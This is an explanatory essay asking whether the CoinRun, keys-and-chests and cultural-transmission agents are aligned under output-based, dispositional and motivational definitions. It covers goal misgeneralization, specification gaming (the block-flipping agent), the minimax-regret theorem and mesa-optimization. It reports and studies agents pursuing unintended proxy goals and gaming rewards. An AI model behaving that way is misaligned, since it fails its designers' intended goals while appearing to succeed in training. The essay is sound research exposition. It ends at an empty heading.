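# Are the CoinRun, keys-and-chests and cultural-transmission agents aligned? Verdicts under output-based, dispositional and motivational definitions

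## Which three agents are in question, and what went wrong with them?

Researchers in AI safety call an AI system aligned, roughly, when it does what its designers want, or at least tries to. Three small game-playing programs have become stock examples of how a system can seem to pass that test in training and then fail it. One runs through the levels of a platform game called CoinRun, another collects keys and opens chests in a maze, and the third visits coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape, learning the route from a partner. Each learned its game well and kept its skills when researchers changed something about the game, but then behaved as if it had a goal that nobody had meant to give it. Whether all three are therefore misaligned depends on what "aligned" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

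### Some reinforcement learning

The three agents were trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent is a neural network that takes in observations, such as the pixels on the screen, and outputs actions, such as moving left or jumping. Its designers write a rule that assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens in the game. At first the agent acts more or less at random. Over a very large number of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an observation, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The rule the agent learns for turning observations into actions is called a policy.

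Reward changes an agent's policy only during training. After that the weights are fixed, and researchers add up reward only to measure performance. An agent that receives zero or negative reward at test will therefore not correct its behaviour, unless training has already given it a policy that reacts to bad results.

A program generates the levels of these games with a fresh layout each time, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one route. A policy that does well on new levels of the same kind has learned something general about the game. It may still fail under a distribution shift, which is a change between the situations an agent trained in and those it meets in testing or use. In all three cases, the researchers created such a shift by changing something that had held throughout training, while keeping the reward rule the same.

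### The agents

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent and the keys-and-chests agent. The CoinRun agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one play-through of a level); nothing else earns a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. During testing, the researchers put it at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent mostly ran past it and kept dodging enemies and clearing obstacles until it reached the right-hand end of the level, where there was usually no coin.

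The keys-and-chests agent moves around a maze, picking up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests it could open. At test the researchers reversed the proportions, so the agent needed only half the keys. It still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

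The sphere-visiting agent comes from a DeepMind project on cultural transmission, which the project defines as learning from others by watching them and retaining that knowledge after they leave. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in a repeating order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent receives a reward of +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each incorrect one. During training, it is accompanied by a scripted bot called the expert, which visits the spheres in the correct order. The expert drops in and out at random so that the agent learns to remember the demonstration and reproduce it alone (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*).

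Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and kept losing reward. Its network takes past reward as an input, so the agent had evidence throughout that the route was wrong.

Verbs like "follow" and "run past" describe only where these agents went, not whether anything inside the network amounts to wanting keys or trusting a partner. Some of the verdicts will depend on whether anything does.

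### Goal misgeneralization, and two things it is not

Langosco and colleagues call the pattern goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent still acts capably after a distribution shift but gets low reward because it now appears to be optimizing something other than the reward it was trained on. The intended goal is what the designers wanted, which was for the agent to get the coin, open chests, or visit the spheres in the right order. The behaviour instead suggests a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. For CoinRun, the obvious candidate is moving right. In the maze it is collecting as many keys as possible and occasionally visiting a chest, and among the spheres it is following the partner.

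An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that is never itself rewarded. Shah and colleagues give a general account of how this happens, which applies easily to CoinRun. One setting of the network's weights might yield a policy of going for the coin, and another a policy of going right. Both policies score equally well on the training levels, so which one the agent learns depends on the tendencies built into the network and the algorithm, or on luck in the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect the tendencies to favour proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended goal, or that give the agent something to aim at more often. They suggest that the second reason explains why the agent learned to pursue keys rather than chests. The proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly in training. Going right always led to the coin in CoinRun, but in keys-and-chests an agent that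 only collected keys and never touched a chest would have received no reward.

A distribution shift can also break an agent's capabilities. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere-visiting agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the behaviour does not serve any goal well, intended or otherwise. With the anti-expert, by contrast, the same agent still found its way around obstacles and kept up with its partner. Competently following the anti-expert also scores worse than doing nothing useful. It leads to a large negative total reward, whereas an agent that stands still or wanders at random in this game usually gets 0 or 1.

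The difference is easy to see in these games but harder to define. Langosco and colleagues ask which of two hypotheses better predicts the path an agent takes through a test level. The first is that the path comes from something pursuing a goal. Averaging over many candidate goals gives the path a probability, A. The second is that the path comes from a device, which follows a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Averaging over many such rules gives a probability, D. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and A is, on average, greater than D.

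The researchers tested this definition in a toy grid maze. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that went to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The definition therefore sorts the easy cases correctly. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, so for CoinRun and for keys and chests the researchers used a weaker standard, that a plausible proxy goal fits what the agent did. That leaves open which proxy it was and whether "goal" is the right word.

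Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the changed game. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would teach it to achieve that goal much faster than training from scratch would. If an agent doesn't meet this condition, they count its failure as one of capability, even if it looks purposeful.

Reward misspecification, a mistake in the reward itself, is a different problem again. Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, set an exercise about a block-stacking task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, but they rewarded the agent for getting the bottom face of the red block above a certain height, so the agent flipped the block over. Researchers call this kind of exploitation specification gaming. The workbook classifies failures by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system is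 acting competently towards a goal. In specification gaming, the data was incorrect and the system acts competently. In goal misgeneralization, the system also acts competently, but the data was not incorrect. In capability failure, the data was not incorrect and the system does not act competently. Langosco and colleagues offer a quicker check based on the agent's score, which is high when the agent exploits a bad reward and low when it has misgeneralized its goal despite a sound one.

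On these tests, the reward was correct in all three games. CoinRun gave reward for getting the coin and never for running right, and the maze gave reward for opening chests and never for collecting keys. In the sphere game, training included a second signal in addition to the reward, which pushed the network to keep track of where the partner was. But an agent can keep track of a partner without following it, and the reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres. The score check fits keys and chests least well, because that agent does open chests and much of what it loses is time. Still, it gets no reward for surplus keys, so there is no flaw in the reward for it to exploit.

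### Where the cases came from

Langosco and colleagues deliberately built the first two cases, the CoinRun test and the keys-and-chests game, in a project that first appeared in 2021 and was published at a machine learning conference the following year. They credit the keys-and-chests game to Matthew Barnett, who suggested it in 2019 as a simple way to make this kind of failure visible. In the earlier version, they used the term "objective robustness failure". They later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification.

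The DeepMind team discovered the third failure while analysing an agent they had trained to learn from demonstrators. The agent would also copy a wrong demonstration, and even repeat the wrong route after the demonstrator had left. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls this unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. Edward Hughes, a member of the team, told Shah and colleagues about the behaviour, and *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) presents it as an example "that we didn't design". According to a follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the behaviour appeared without any adjustment, whereas one of the purpose-built examples needed a good deal of it before it showed the failure clearly.

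That is fair, with one qualification. The DeepMind team found the fault, but Shah and colleagues built the anti-expert on purpose to bring it out. This history matters for estimating how often such failures happen, because, as Shah and colleagues concede, examples designed to show a failure are poor evidence of how likely it is. It matters much less for whether a given agent is aligned, which depends on the agent rather than on why anyone tested it.

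### Three ways of asking whether an agent is aligned

A bookkeeper whose accounts are always accurate, but only because an auditor checks every page, is aligned with the firm under an output-based definition, because the firm receives the accounts it wanted. Under a dispositional definition, the answer depends on what the bookkeeper would do across a stated range of situations, which might include a year without audits even if that year never comes. Under a motivational definition, it depends on what the bookkeeper is trying to do, or why, and the firm would not have chosen fear of the auditor as the reason.

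In its training levels, the CoinRun agent is much like the bookkeeper. It reliably gets the coin, apparently because the coin is placed where the agent was already heading.

Each of these definitions needs a fixed account of what the designers wanted, so the verdicts on the three agents use the intended goals stated in the papers. Those goals could be disputed. The DeepMind team set out to make an agent that imitates, and an agent that follows its partner to every wrong sphere is arguably doing what they asked, but to excess. If the intended goal and the definition of alignment both varied at once, it would be unclear which had changed the verdict, so this dispute is left until after the verdicts, for the discussion of why the definitions disagree.

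## What do output-based and dispositional definitions require?

Alignment is a relation between two things, so Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask anyone who uses the word to say what is being aligned and to what. For the three game-playing agents, the target is the intended goals, but output-based, dispositional and motivational definitions differ on what is being aligned.

### Definitions that look at what the agent does

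The least demanding output-based definition is impact alignment, which requires only that an agent do nothing people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Taken literally, every agent in a small computer game passes, since missing a coin endangers nobody. An agent can fail only if "bad" means bad by the standard of the intended goal, as touching a wrong sphere is. Even then, the definition only requires the agent to avoid certain actions, so an agent that stands still in the sphere game passes because it touches no wrong sphere.

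Behaviour alignment requires more. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as creating an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". The agent that stands still fails this test, because its designers wanted it to visit spheres. Kenton and colleagues point out that the phrase doesn't specify whose wants count, or whether "wants" means instructions, preferences revealed by choices, well-being or the values of a whole society. These can conflict for a chatbot with millions of users, but they mostly coincide in a game with a stated goal, which makes the games convenient for comparing definitions.

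The most demanding of the three is what Jha and colleagues call task reliability. A system is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned insofar as its outputs "fall short of the maximally competent outputs" in any respect. Alignment here is a match between measurable behaviour on a task and what the developers intend. Misalignment in this sense comes in degrees, so a CoinRun agent that gets the coin in 99 levels and runs into an enemy in the hundredth is slightly misaligned.

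Judging alignment by task reliability also does not distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from pursuing the right one badly. The sphere-visiting agent's capability failure with a flipped view therefore counts as misalignment too. This is crude for anyone who wants to know why an agent failed, but reliability may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

Jha and colleagues argue that researchers use "alignment" for several ideals that can conflict, and they don't recommend task reliability over the others. They place the goal misgeneralization papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues in another tradition, which is concerned with what powerful future systems will optimize for. Researchers in that tradition discuss the goals of present-day systems as a stand-in for those of future ones. So the researchers who made these agents famous were not mainly asking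 whether the agents were reliable.

In practice, much alignment research in 2026 works with behaviour, even where the official definition also mentions goals and values. Researchers can observe what a system does, but they still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, the most advanced systems have. The three agents' behaviour is also easier to establish than their goals. People who disagree about the CoinRun agent's goal can still agree, after watching the same recording, that it ran past the coin.

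### Can outcomes show misalignment?

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that they cannot do so alone. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal or whatever the user would have endorsed. If nobody fixes the intention beforehand, people can describe almost any bad result as unintended afterwards, and "misaligned" then means little more than that something went wrong.

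Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect. It's also unclear how long to wait before giving a verdict. Negligence law avoids this by judging an act on what was knowable when the person acted, and Großmann thinks alignment should work the same way. A definition based on consequences could also count a misaligned system as aligned because it happened to do no harm.

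A defender of output-based definitions can accept most of this. Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance, and an output-based definition can do that. In the games, the reward rules were set before any agent played the altered levels. Every episode also ends, so no distant consequences can change the verdict. The defender can also separate outputs from outcomes. If a bug deleted the coin just as the agent jumped for it, the outcome would be bad even though nothing was wrong with the jump.

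Output-based definitions have more trouble with misaligned systems that do no harm. Under these definitions, the CoinRun agent is aligned as long as coins stay by the right-hand wall and becomes misaligned when somebody moves them, although its weights haven't changed. If the agent is misaligned even in its training levels, the misalignment must lie in something other than its outputs, which an output-based definition can't capture.

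Under an output-based definition, an agent can become misaligned without changing, just as a map can become inaccurate when someone moves a road. But people who call the CoinRun agent misaligned usually mean that something was wrong with it all along. They need a definition that depends on more than what the agent has done so far.

### Definitions that look at what the agent would do

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and dispositional definitions treat alignment in the same way.

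One of these definitions has the misleading name of intent alignment. It starts from the agent's behavioural objective, the goal the agent appears to be optimizing for. Ideally, this is the objective that inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour, would recover if it worked perfectly and had unlimited data. The agent is intent aligned if a policy that pursued this objective without mistakes would be impact aligned.

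Judging the flawless policy keeps incompetence from affecting the verdict. Suppose an agent heads for the coin in every level but often falls into a pit on the way. Its outputs are poor, but a flawless policy with the same objective would get every coin, so the agent is intent aligned. It lacks capability robustness, the ability to do well by its own behavioural objective in unfamiliar conditions. An agent with both intent alignment and capability robustness should also be impact aligned. An impact-aligned agent doesn't necessarily have both, because an agent with the wrong objective may never meet a situation where the error matters.

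Output-based and dispositional definitions don't require an intention inside the network. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues follow the researcher Paul Christiano in using "intent alignment" for an agent that is trying to do what a human wants. That definition is motivational, as is inner alignment, which concerns an objective that the network contains and optimizes.

The verdict also depends on how much power the definition gives the flawless policy. A weak robot whose only objective is to win at chess is harmless, because all it can do is make decent moves. A flawless policy with the same objective and more ways to act might win more easily by poisoning its opponent. This problem hardly affects the three agents, because their games allow only a few kinds of action.

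Finding the behavioural objective is more of a problem for these definitions. No amount of data from CoinRun's training levels can distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". Somebody has to choose other levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the answer may depend on which levels they choose.

Zare (2026) makes a similar point in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, an article about emotion and character in large language models. Zare borrows Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and one who acts rightly despite being inclined to do otherwise. The two may do the same thing on a given day, so an evaluator who sees only approved outputs can't tell them apart. Zare therefore asks whether a system's dispositions hold up when researchers perturb it, put it in unfamiliar situations or change its incentives.

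In Zare's account, a disposition is virtuous to the extent that the system reliably reaches appropriate states "across a relevant distribution of contexts and perturbations". The system must also act for reasons that survive superficial changes, which is a motivational requirement rather than a dispositional one. Whether a system meets the dispositional requirement depends heavily on which contexts count as relevant. Zare concedes that nobody can read the standard of appropriateness off the system's internal states, so people have to supply it. They also have to supply the distribution of contexts.

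### Every disposition needs a range and weights

If an aligned agent is one that would do what was wanted, the definition needs to specify a range of situations. Every trained agent fails in some situations, as the sphere-visiting agent did when its view was upside down. Most also succeed in some. For example, an agent that only ever runs right does excellently in levels where the coin is at the right. Without a stated range, the same agent could therefore count as aligned or misaligned. If the range included every conceivable situation, no agent would count as aligned.

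Besides a range of situations, the definition needs a rule for how much each one counts. Suppose the range includes levels with the coin by the wall and levels with the coin elsewhere, and the agent fails only when the coin is elsewhere. Whether it passes depends on the rule, which might weight each level by how often the agent is likely to meet it, treat all levels equally, or judge the agent by its worst result.

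Jha and colleagues also distinguish doing what people want from avoiding what they don't want, because in practice people check different behaviour for each. One can test whether a system performs a task by giving it the task, but testing whether it avoids everything unwanted requires looking at far more of what it might do. The two can still be logically equivalent, since a system that does only what people want does nothing unwanted.

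Output-based definitions also have a range and weights. The range is the set of levels the agent actually meets, and each level is weighted by how often it comes up. Circumstances therefore determine both, whereas under a dispositional definition whoever gives the verdict chooses them.

### When a level can tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides the mathematics to make this exact. The paper is about preventing goal misgeneralization in training and doesn't define alignment, but its terms can express a definition.

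Here θ is a level and π is a policy. R is the reward function for the intended goal, and R̃ is the reward function for a proxy goal. The expected return of π on θ is the total discounted reward the policy earns there on average. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level does not push an agent to stop pursuing the proxy, because an agent that pursues it perfectly also gets the best possible return for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return for the intended goal by more than a threshold C.

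In a tiny version of one of their mazes, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching square 1, the corner, for the first time. With γ = 0.9, a reward is worth 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second, and so on.

If the cheese is in the corner, going left twice is the best policy for both goals and returns 0.9, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is on square 5, the best policy for the intended goal is to go right twice, which also returns 0.9. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there earns 0, which is 0.9 less than the best policy, so this level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

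Another mouse might run to the corner, turn round and fetch the cheese on its sixth step, for a return of about 0.59. It does as well on the proxy goal as the mouse that stays there. This is why the definition requires only that at least one of the best policies for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal.

Moving the cheese out of the corner doesn't always produce a distinguishing level. If the cheese is on square 2, a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese on the way and gets the best possible return. A test level distinguishes the two goals only if they require different routes.

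A level distribution, Λ, specifies which levels can occur and how likely each one is. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment, where β is larger than α. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. Because training is imperfect, ε sets the largest shortfall in average return that a policy can have and still count as approximately optimal.

Theorem 1 applies when returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, then there is a policy with all of these properties:

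- In training, its average return for the intended goal is within ε of the best possible.
- In deployment, it is optimal for the proxy goal.
- In deployment, its average return for the intended goal falls short of the best possible by more than β times C.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level and, by doing so, loses more than C in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in the other levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average loss in training is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

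Now suppose the mouse trains with the cheese in the corner 98% of the time and on square 5 the other 2%, so α is 0.02. The mouse that always stays in the corner averages 0.882, against a best possible 0.9. If ε is also 0.02, its shortfall of 0.018 is small enough to pass. In deployment, suppose the cheese is on square 5 in 90% of levels, so β is 0.9. The same mouse now averages 0.09, a shortfall of 0.81. With C at 0.8, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.72.

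The condition on α is sufficient but not necessary for such a policy to exist. If ε were 0.019, α would be too large for the theorem to apply, but the mouse's shortfall of 0.018 would still be small enough to pass. The theorem also shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether training does produce one depends on the tendencies of the network and the algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem.

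Their experiments suggest that the share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent misgeneralization varies a good deal between games. In a full-sized maze with the cheese usually in the corner, agents trained in the standard way misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In another maze, where the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually had the cheese on it, about 1% was enough. They also tested a version of keys and chests. In CoinRun's original training, none of the levels were distinguishing (α = 0), so even perfect optimization would not have favored the coin over the right-hand wall.

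Under a simple dispositional definition in the same notation, an agent is aligned over Λ if its average return for the intended goal is within a stated tolerance of the best possible. With a tolerance of 0.05, the mouse that goes to the corner is aligned over the training distribution and misaligned over the deployment distribution. Both verdicts are correct, even though the mouse's policy is the same in each case.

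The weights can also be set by an adversary instead of an expected mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an adversary who chooses the distribution that maximizes the policy's regret, which is its average shortfall from optimal. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will be within ε of optimal on any distribution over the levels in question. Such a policy would satisfy a very strict dispositional definition, but the guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose from, so it doesn't apply to upside-down levels if nobody included them.

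### Could the agent have done better?

A shortfall in return doesn't reveal its cause. A mouse that heads for the cheese and gets stuck scores as badly as one that sits in the corner. Intent alignment deals with this by imagining a flawless policy. A test first used on language models that write computer code takes a more practical route. It counts a system as misaligned if these conditions all hold:

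- The system produces one output when the user would prefer another.
- The system is capable of producing the preferred output.
- The system is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants the one from situations in which the user wants the other.

"Capable" includes abilities the system doesn't normally show but would show with a better prompt, or after further training on far less data than the original training used. One can also infer an ability if the system succeeds at another task that requires it.

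The test's first positive result came from code-writing models. A model wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider in larger models. The model could evidently write better code, since it did so after correct examples. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers assumed, but did not show, that a little training would teach the model to recognize such an instruction, so the evidence for the last condition was weaker.

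The three conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. An agent might pursue a goal its designers didn't want and also lack the skill to do what they did want. It would fail the second condition, so the test couldn't show that it was misaligned. The possible results are therefore "misaligned" and "not shown to be misaligned", and the test can't establish that an agent is aligned.

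The game-playing agents take no written prompts, so the natural way to check their abilities is a little further training, as Shah and colleagues propose. Unfamiliar input is a bigger worry for the games than for the code. Buggy code is common in the data that code models learn from, so a few bugs in a prompt were unlikely to disrupt the model's output, but the CoinRun agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level. Before counting its failure as misalignment by this test, one has to rule out that the network couldn't process the unfamiliar scene.

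### Do trained agents have dispositions at all?

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in some regular way outside training, but it might not. Training constrains behaviour only in the situations it includes. Elsewhere, the agent might do one thing in one level and something unrelated in the next. There would still be facts about what it would do, but its behaviour would be too irregular to count as much of a disposition.

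Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such regularities in small maze-running agents. Their main analysis covers 108 agents. Each first learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained again with a red or black object as the goal. The maze never contained more than one object during training.

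Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, drawn from a set of 24. The set included one colour and two shapes that none of the agents had trained on. Each of the 276 possible pairs served as a test environment. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score for each object should be enough to predict them, with the agent choosing the higher-scoring object more often. Brown and Young fitted such scores to three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The preferences also reflected the agent's training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference for features of the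 first goal often persisted after the second round of training.

This is good evidence that agents of this general kind can have stable dispositions in situations they never trained on, but it doesn't establish what the CoinRun agent's disposition is. Brown and Young's agents chose between two visible objects, while the main alternative to the coin in CoinRun is a direction, or perhaps the wall at the end of the level. Comparable evidence would require many CoinRun levels that separate these possibilities, and a test of whether an account based on some of them predicts the agent's behaviour in the others.

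Coherence also isn't the same as alignment, because an agent that always preferred the wrong object would get a perfect score for consistency. Most of the pairs had no right answer, because the agent hadn't been trained to reach either object.

### What to ask about each agent

The output-based questions below concern the levels an agent actually meets. The dispositional questions need a stated range of levels, and the obvious choices are the training levels, the altered levels, or a mixture of the two in stated proportions.

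| Definition or test | Question |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | Does the agent do anything that is bad by the intended goal? |
| Behaviour alignment | Does the agent do what its designers wanted? |
| Task reliability | How far does the agent fall short of the best possible play? |
| Intent alignment | Would a flawless policy with the agent's behavioural objective do anything that is bad by the intended goal? |
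| Disposition over a stated range | With stated weights on the levels, does the agent's return for the intended goal stay within a stated tolerance of the best possible? |
| Capability-relative test | Does the agent do worse than its designers want, although it could do better and can tell the relevant situations apart? |

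## What do motivational definitions require, and when does a trained network have a goal?

Motivational definitions judge an agent by what it was trying to do, or why. Suppose a supplier sends a bookkeeper a wrong invoice, and the bookkeeper enters the wrong figure. The accounts are inaccurate, so the bookkeeper has fallen short on task reliability, but nobody would say that the bookkeeper was working against the firm. Motivational definitions therefore set such errors aside. To apply these definitions to a neural network, we must first decide when a network is trying to do anything.

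### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the best-known motivational definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or fail to foresee a side effect that H would hate. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because "aligned" describes motives, not knowledge or ability. For the same reason, learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

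Christiano gives the example of an assistant who goes to the shop to buy apples for H, thinking H likes them, when H prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, the assistant is not trying to do what H wants, because the particular thing H wants is for it to buy oranges. The definition instead uses the *de dicto* reading, which asks whether the assistant is trying to "do what H wants", whatever that turns out to be. The apple-buyer is trying to do that, so it is aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask which fruit H prefers before setting out.

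This reading is hard to apply to game-playing agents. An agent needs some notion of H to try to do whatever H wants, and an agent that sees only a maze has nothing from which to form one. Christiano allows that talk of alignment may stop being meaningful when a system is too limited to recognize its operator, so one could declare the definition inapplicable to all such agents. Applying it to them requires the *de re* reading, which Christiano considers defensible but likes less. Under that reading, an agent is aligned if it is trying to achieve the intended goal, such as getting the coin.

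Under the *de re* reading, a mistake about what the designers want counts against an agent, but a mistake about the rest of the world does not. Someone who sets out to buy oranges and finds the shop sold out was still trying to buy oranges. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith similarly reserves "misaligned behavior" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it isn't misaligned in this sense.

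Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it's unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He argues that a system's motive can differ from what its training optimized. Evolution, for example, optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to maximize it. If motives always matched what training optimized, goal misgeneralization would be impossible, and all three game-playing agents would automatically have the right motive because they trained on a correct reward.

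### Harm for reasons the designers would not endorse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a system's behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. This definition does not use the word "trying". An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a system might make a joke about death that would normally be funny to a user who is at a funeral. If nobody told the system about the funeral, the harm is a mistake and not misalignment.

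Shah, Irpan and colleagues say, as shorthand, that a misaligned system causes harm "knowingly", but they use the word broadly. A system counts as knowing something if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system could never put it into words. Tendencies that training has built in also count, like a person's unconscious biases. A lending program that rejects more applicants from a minority group can therefore be misaligned even if it isn't trying to harm anyone.

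The two definitions can disagree about false beliefs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues imagine a trading system whose training rewarded it for making money and penalized it only when insider trading was discovered. The system might come to believe that its trades were legitimate. Under Christiano's definition, that could count as an honest mistake. The DeepMind group count it as misalignment, because the training process produced the belief. They excuse a false belief only if the system lacked the information to do better.

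In a game, "harm" has to mean a bad result as measured by the intended goal. Shah, Irpan and colleagues list goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as the two sources of misalignment. They describe goal misgeneralization as a case where the system has learned an unintended goal. Whether the three agents have learned any goal is part of the dispute, so this classification doesn't settle the verdict on them.

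### Three standards for having a goal

Under the most permissive, interpretive standard, an agent has a goal if people can usefully describe its behaviour as pursuing that goal. Shah and colleagues adopt a version of this in their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if the system can be seen as performing the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The system doesn't have to represent the goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it, but they do want the task to be non-trivial, so a stone doesn't count as having the goal of lying still.

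By this standard, an agent can have several goals at once. While the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that runs there has both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner. If the cheese is moved and the mouse still runs to the corner, it has only the second goal, although nothing about the mouse has changed. A motivational definition that relies on the interpretive standard is therefore close to a dispositional one.

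The representational standard requires the network to contain a representation of the goal that guides what the agent does. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a demanding version, in which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the world, another predicts how an action would change it, and the third estimates reward. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the estimated reward. Under this standard, an outcome is a goal of PlaNet's if its reward estimates depend on a robust representation of that outcome.

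Langosco and colleagues used model-free training, so no part of their agents is designed to predict what an action will do to the game. Ngo and colleagues think that a model-free network could still learn to plan implicitly, but they say it is an open question how far existing ones do. In a simple car-racing game, networks did learn one ingredient of planning, predicting the results of their actions, as a by-product of learning to drive.

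A weaker version of the standard does not require prediction. A network might meet it by using a representation of where the cheese is to move towards it, without representing what will happen when it arrives. This would not be planning in Ngo and colleagues' sense.

The strictest standard, search, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and others. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger mentioned Dennett's stance as one existing account of optimization, then gave a mechanistic account in which a system is an optimizer if it internally carries out some sort of search according to an objective. The search might be over possible actions, plans or strategies.

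Training is itself a search through possible settings of the network's weights. Its objective is called the base objective, which in the games is the reward. A trained network that also searches is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Ngo and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the problem of getting a policy to learn desirable internally represented goals.

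A network might learn only a set of rules, such as "jump if there is a gap ahead" and "otherwise go right". It might finish every level, but it doesn't search through anything, so it has no mesa-objective to compare with the reward. It is therefore neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned, and the right verdict is "not applicable". This verdict doesn't show that the network is reliable.

If nobody knows whether a network searches, the verdict is "undetermined". Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it. Their networks also have no memory and choose each action from a single image of the game, so any search would have to fit into one pass through the network, which makes search less likely but doesn't rule it out. A network with memory is a more promising place to look for search, and *Path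 Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes mechanistically how one such network plans in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

The search standard may be too strict for a definition about motives. People often act with a purpose without comparing alternatives, as when they walk home by their usual route. If they are trying to get home, then trying doesn't always involve search at the time. Anyone who wants "trying" to mean roughly the same for networks as for people has a reason to prefer the representational standard.

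### A test for goal-directed behaviour

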